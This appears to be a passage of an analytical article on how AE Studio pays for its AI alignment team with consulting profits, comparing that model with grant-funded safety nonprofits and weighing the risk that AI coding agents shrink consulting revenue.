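Consulting could come closer to covering the alignment budget. AE Studio has about 160 people, so about 135 work outside the alignment team. To cover $4.5 million to $6 million a year without grants, the company would need an annual profit of $33,000 to $44,000 from each of them. If each brought in $200,000 in fees and the company kept 20% (both figures are guesses), it would make $40,000 per person, or $5.4 million in total. This suggests that the consultancy could just about pay for a team of 25, with little left for the owners, new startups or anything else. Grants probably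 allow the team to be this large.

In 2023, AE Studio said it gives 5% of its revenue to charity, the only formula it has published for giving money away. It can't be using that formula to set its research budget. A $4.5 million budget would require $90 million in revenue, or more than $560,000 per employee, which is implausibly high for a consultancy. If the pledge is instead 5% of profits, the profits alone would have to be $90 million.

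AIAF is a charity, so AE Studio could now count gifts to the foundation toward its 5% pledge. It would then meet the pledge partly by funding its own research agenda, and other charities might receive less than before. The company has not said whether it does this.

### Who decides

In 2025 AE Studio listed Rosenblatt as chief executive, Diogo de Lucena as chief scientist and head of its safety research, and Vaiana as director of research and development. All three co-wrote the GRAM paper, so they were evidently still involved in 2026, although their titles may have changed. There appears to be no public account of who approves the alignment budget. Because the company has no investors, Rosenblatt presumably has the final say on the total, while de Lucena and Vaiana choose among projects. Rosenblatt's ownership share is not public.

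AE Studio has been more open about how a project runs. It tells applicants that outside researchers "provide the vision and our researchers make their ideas a reality." A research manager turns the idea into a plan with milestones, looks for dead ends early, and keeps leaders, the outside researchers and the funders informed. GRAM followed this pattern fairly closely. It builds on gradient routing, which Alex Cloud, one of the paper's outside co-authors, had published with colleagues in 2024. AE Studio's engineers developed the idea further and tested it in a larger, more realistic setting.

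The company has not published its criteria for choosing among outsiders' ideas. Its own researchers have some influence, since it expects them to help guide the direction of the work. Funders also have some influence, because a project that wins a grant doesn't have to compete for a share of the company's profits. This is in slight tension with AIAF's aim of backing "the bets that typical funding models neglect", since an idea that the British government or Anthropic will pay for is not very neglected. Profits are probably most useful early, when a researcher has an idea but no results to show a funder.

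AE Studio's owners have no publicly known obligation to keep funding alignment research. Money they have already given to AIAF must stay in charitable use, but they can keep future profits, put them into new startups, or sell the company to someone with no interest in alignment. They could commit themselves through a binding pledge or by giving the foundation a share of AE Studio, but they have announced neither.

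## Comparison with grant-funded safety organizations

Grant-funded nonprofits have no guarantee of future money either, but they usually have a signed agreement for a fixed sum. To get it, they had to convince someone outside the organization that the work was worth funding. AE Studio can skip that step when it spends its own profits. Rosenblatt can presumably approve an idea right away and put an engineer on it as soon as one is free. The size of this advantage depends on how long it takes to get a grant, which varies enormously.

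### A competitive grant round

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its fund, the Alignment Project, on July 30, 2025. Applicants had six weeks to describe their problem in up to 500 words, with a timeline and a rough budget. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

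Fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded, and nearly all the rejections came at the 500-word stage. About 59% of shortlisted applicants succeeded. They worked on their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert who did not sit on the judging panel. A project funded by consulting profits may never get that kind of criticism before it starts.

The application guidance also allowed each of the fund's backers to score proposals by its own criteria. Besides Anthropic, the backers now include Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total.

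The fund promised in its guidance to make decisions by November 19, 2025. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced its researchers' awards 23 weeks after the application deadline, on February 19, 2026, though the winners may have heard privately earlier. Even so, someone who had a good idea when the fund opened probably waited six months or more for the money. Two AE Studio engineers could have tested the idea in a pilot and dropped it in that time.

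The UK AI Security Institute pays winners monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A group that wins £600,000 for a year's work must find the first £50,000 itself, and another £50,000 if the first payment takes a month to arrive. The institute would consider a single payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A university or a profitable consultancy can cover this gap more easily than a new nonprofit can, so consulting income helps a company take grants as well as do without them. However, for-profit applicants must accept extra terms.

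The fund's future is also uncertain. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. It later wrote on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Part of the reason may be that researchers from the team that ran the fund had left to help start a new organization, Resolution.

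### A grant of $160 million in six weeks

Resolution works on alignment theory and experiments, and plans to have AI do much of the research. Geoffrey Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

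AE Studio's profits are too small to match Resolution's grant. If AE Studio pays its 25 alignment researchers a total of $4.5 million to $6 million a year, the guaranteed part of the grant would cover their pay for 18 to 24 years. Resolution plans to spend it faster, since it wants 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Grants can now compete on speed too, at least for some people. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI safety grants explained that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. AE Studio probably needs about as few people to agree. The same post describes a $10 million grant approved 12 days after the first conversation. But that money went to Jacob Tsimerman, who has a Fields Medal, and Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so an unknown researcher with a strange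 idea is unlikely to get the same treatment.

Small grants are a better test of whether unproven researchers need a company like AE Studio to fund them. Timaeus, a research group whose members helped found Resolution, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people using Manifund, a platform that lets chosen individuals give money away on their own judgment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calculates that if the $143,000 had bought equity, the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That figure reflects how much money Timaeus later attracted, not what its research achieved, and Manifund chose its best example. Even so, the example shows that philanthropists can back an unproven group early and with little money, which is supposed to be the main advantage of funding research from profits.

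Resolution's weakness is that Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. AE Studio has many clients, so losing one would probably hurt it less, although nobody outside the company knows how much of its revenue comes from its largest client.

### What outsiders can check

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, is closer in size to AE Studio's alignment team. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reported that FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The commitments, which may cover several years, came from at least five funders, so FAR.AI could survive a refusal from any one of them more easily than Resolution could.

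On its page *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI posts its tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and its application for charitable status. Others disclose more. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment nonprofits, has already published its audited accounts in *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. A charity's accounts let donors see what its research costs, though not whether the research is any good. AE Studio, as a private company, has no duty to publish such documents.

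FAR.AI also sells consulting, under stricter published rules than AE Studio appears to have. It caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, or charities acting for them, at 10% of its total, and promises to disclose the share it gets from consulting for them. It has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. Confidentiality agreements still prevent it from discussing some work, such as tests of unreleased models.

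The research group Epoch AI, another nonprofit, runs a small cross-subsidy. It tries to charge clients at least what industry consultants would and spends any profit mainly on public research, but grants matter far more to it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and about 96% of the money with a stated amount came from Coefficient Giving.

### Whether self-funding buys independence

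AE Studio wrote on its alignment page that being self-funded left it "free from the perverse, short-sighted incentives" that affect others. The Alignment Project's grant criteria partly support this claim. It judged proposals on feasibility, clear outputs and the team's track record, which all count against an unusual idea from an outsider. But it also rewarded novelty, and the winners' fields ranged from mathematics to economics and cognitive science.

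The more serious problem is that there are few large funders. By the best guesses in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the listed funders' AI safety money in 2025. Its share should fall to about 56% in 2026 as others expand. These totals may count some grants twice, but a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turned down in 2025 clearly had few other places to ask for a large sum. Small funders can also be unreliable. The Long-Term Future Fund, which once supported AE Studio's lead researcher on self-other overlap, is in a transitional period and may pay late.

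Consulting clients care about getting their software on time and have no reason to care which alignment ideas AE Studio tests. Moving an engineer from consulting to research costs the company all the fees that engineer would have brought in, because it pays the salary either way. When an important client has a deadline, the company will be tempted to move the engineer back. A grant with milestones would discourage this, since the company could lose the money if it neglected the research.

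There is no public sign that AE Studio has pulled people off its research team in this way, and keeping a core team presumably helps prevent it. The company's research and client work do share an approach. AE Studio tells research applicants that it takes "the same client-centric approach to research", and it counts experience managing clients as a bonus.

Some grant-funded groups are more independent of AI companies than AE Studio is. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier AI companies' employees, though it does use large amounts of free access to their models. AE Studio's profits can't make it independent in this way while its nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, takes money from Anthropic. It would need a rule like METR's, which a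 company could adopt as easily as a charity.

### AI coding agents and consulting profits

The profits may be at risk. Clients are using AI to demand lower fees or do more work in-house, according to *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, wants its advisers to cut their prices or replace hourly billing with fixed or performance-based fees. HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026) describes clients reopening contracts before they are due for renewal.

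So far the industry's revenue has not collapsed. The same Financial Times report cites an estimate that spending on technology consultants will rise 8% in 2026, to $420 billion. The firms most like AE Studio, which write custom software, are doing worse than that:

- EPAM, a large American firm, cut its forecast for 2026 growth from 4.0–6.5% to 3.2–4.2%, as 93.5 The Lloyd reported in August. Third-quarter revenue then rose only 2.3%, to $1.426 billion, according to EPAM (2026).
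- Globant, which is based in Argentina, expects its revenue to fall by up to 1.1% this year, even though the annualized revenue of its AI services has doubled (Ponasso (2026), in *Globant aceleró su apuesta por la inteligencia artificial, pero sus ingresos cayeron*).

Investors expect worse. Globant has lost 80% of its market value since early 2025, according to Gestión's *Perdió 80% de su valor de mercado* (2026). The company now sells teams of AI agents, supervised by engineers, that finish consulting tasks in days instead of almost two months.

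Forrester's *The “Death” Of IT Services Is Greatly Exaggerated* argues the opposite, saying that coding is only about a third of the effort in a project and that companies need help redesigning their work around AI. By that estimate, agents that did all the coding would cut the labor in a project by a third, and each consultant could finish 50% more projects.

Applying any of this to AE Studio is inference, because its revenue is private and it is much smaller than these firms. It sells AI expertise, which clients still want, but also custom apps, which they can increasingly build themselves. The table starts from the same guess as before, that 135 people each bring in $200,000 in fees at a 20% margin.

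| Scenario | Fees per person | Profit per person | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | $200,000 | $40,000 | $5.4 million |
| Prices fall 10%, same output | $180,000 | $20,000 | $2.7 million |
| Prices fall 20%, same output | $160,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Prices fall 20%, output rises 50% | $240,000 | $80,000 | $10.8 million |

A modest fall in prices could wipe out the research money while the consultancy still looked busy. AI could also double the profit, but only if AE Studio found 50% more work to do. The bad outcomes are most likely if AI improves quickly, which is also when AE Studio thinks alignment research is most urgent.

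### The effect of more philanthropy

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 and expects to commit more than $1 billion that year. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Resolution hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and newly rich Anthropic shareholders will add much more, though that depends on the two companies' eventual value.

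AE Studio's estimated alignment payroll equals about 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 and about 0.5% of what it expects to commit in 2026. AE Studio's cross-subsidy therefore matters much less than it did as a source of money for the field. It is still useful for ideas that funders turn down. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing even good proposals, and says its main constraint is staff time.

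It also reports that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them. This shortage favors a company that can turn experienced engineers into alignment researchers. But philanthropists could pay AE Studio to do that without any need for consulting profits.

Surplus, a 2026 startup incubator co-organized by Manifund, argues that the new money is a reason to start companies rather than charities. Charities can buy from companies and invest in them, so founders can earn philanthropic money without running a nonprofit. Surplus calls this a "$100B market waiting to be constructed". Its other arguments, about investors' money and customer feedback, resemble those AE Studio made in 2024, but it adds that equity attracts better staff.

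That figure is hard to believe for now. The funders in the bulletin expect to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, and much of it will go to salaries and computing rather than outside suppliers. A commenter also pointed out that about half of Surplus's example organizations were nonprofits or essentially nonprofit arms inside companies. Investors could also still pull a safety company away from its purpose, a concern readers raised with AE Studio in 2024.

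AE Studio is well placed to be one of these suppliers because it already has engineers, research managers and a nonprofit that can accept donations. But if it charged charities its normal rates for alignment research, donors would add to its profits, which is the reverse of the original plan.
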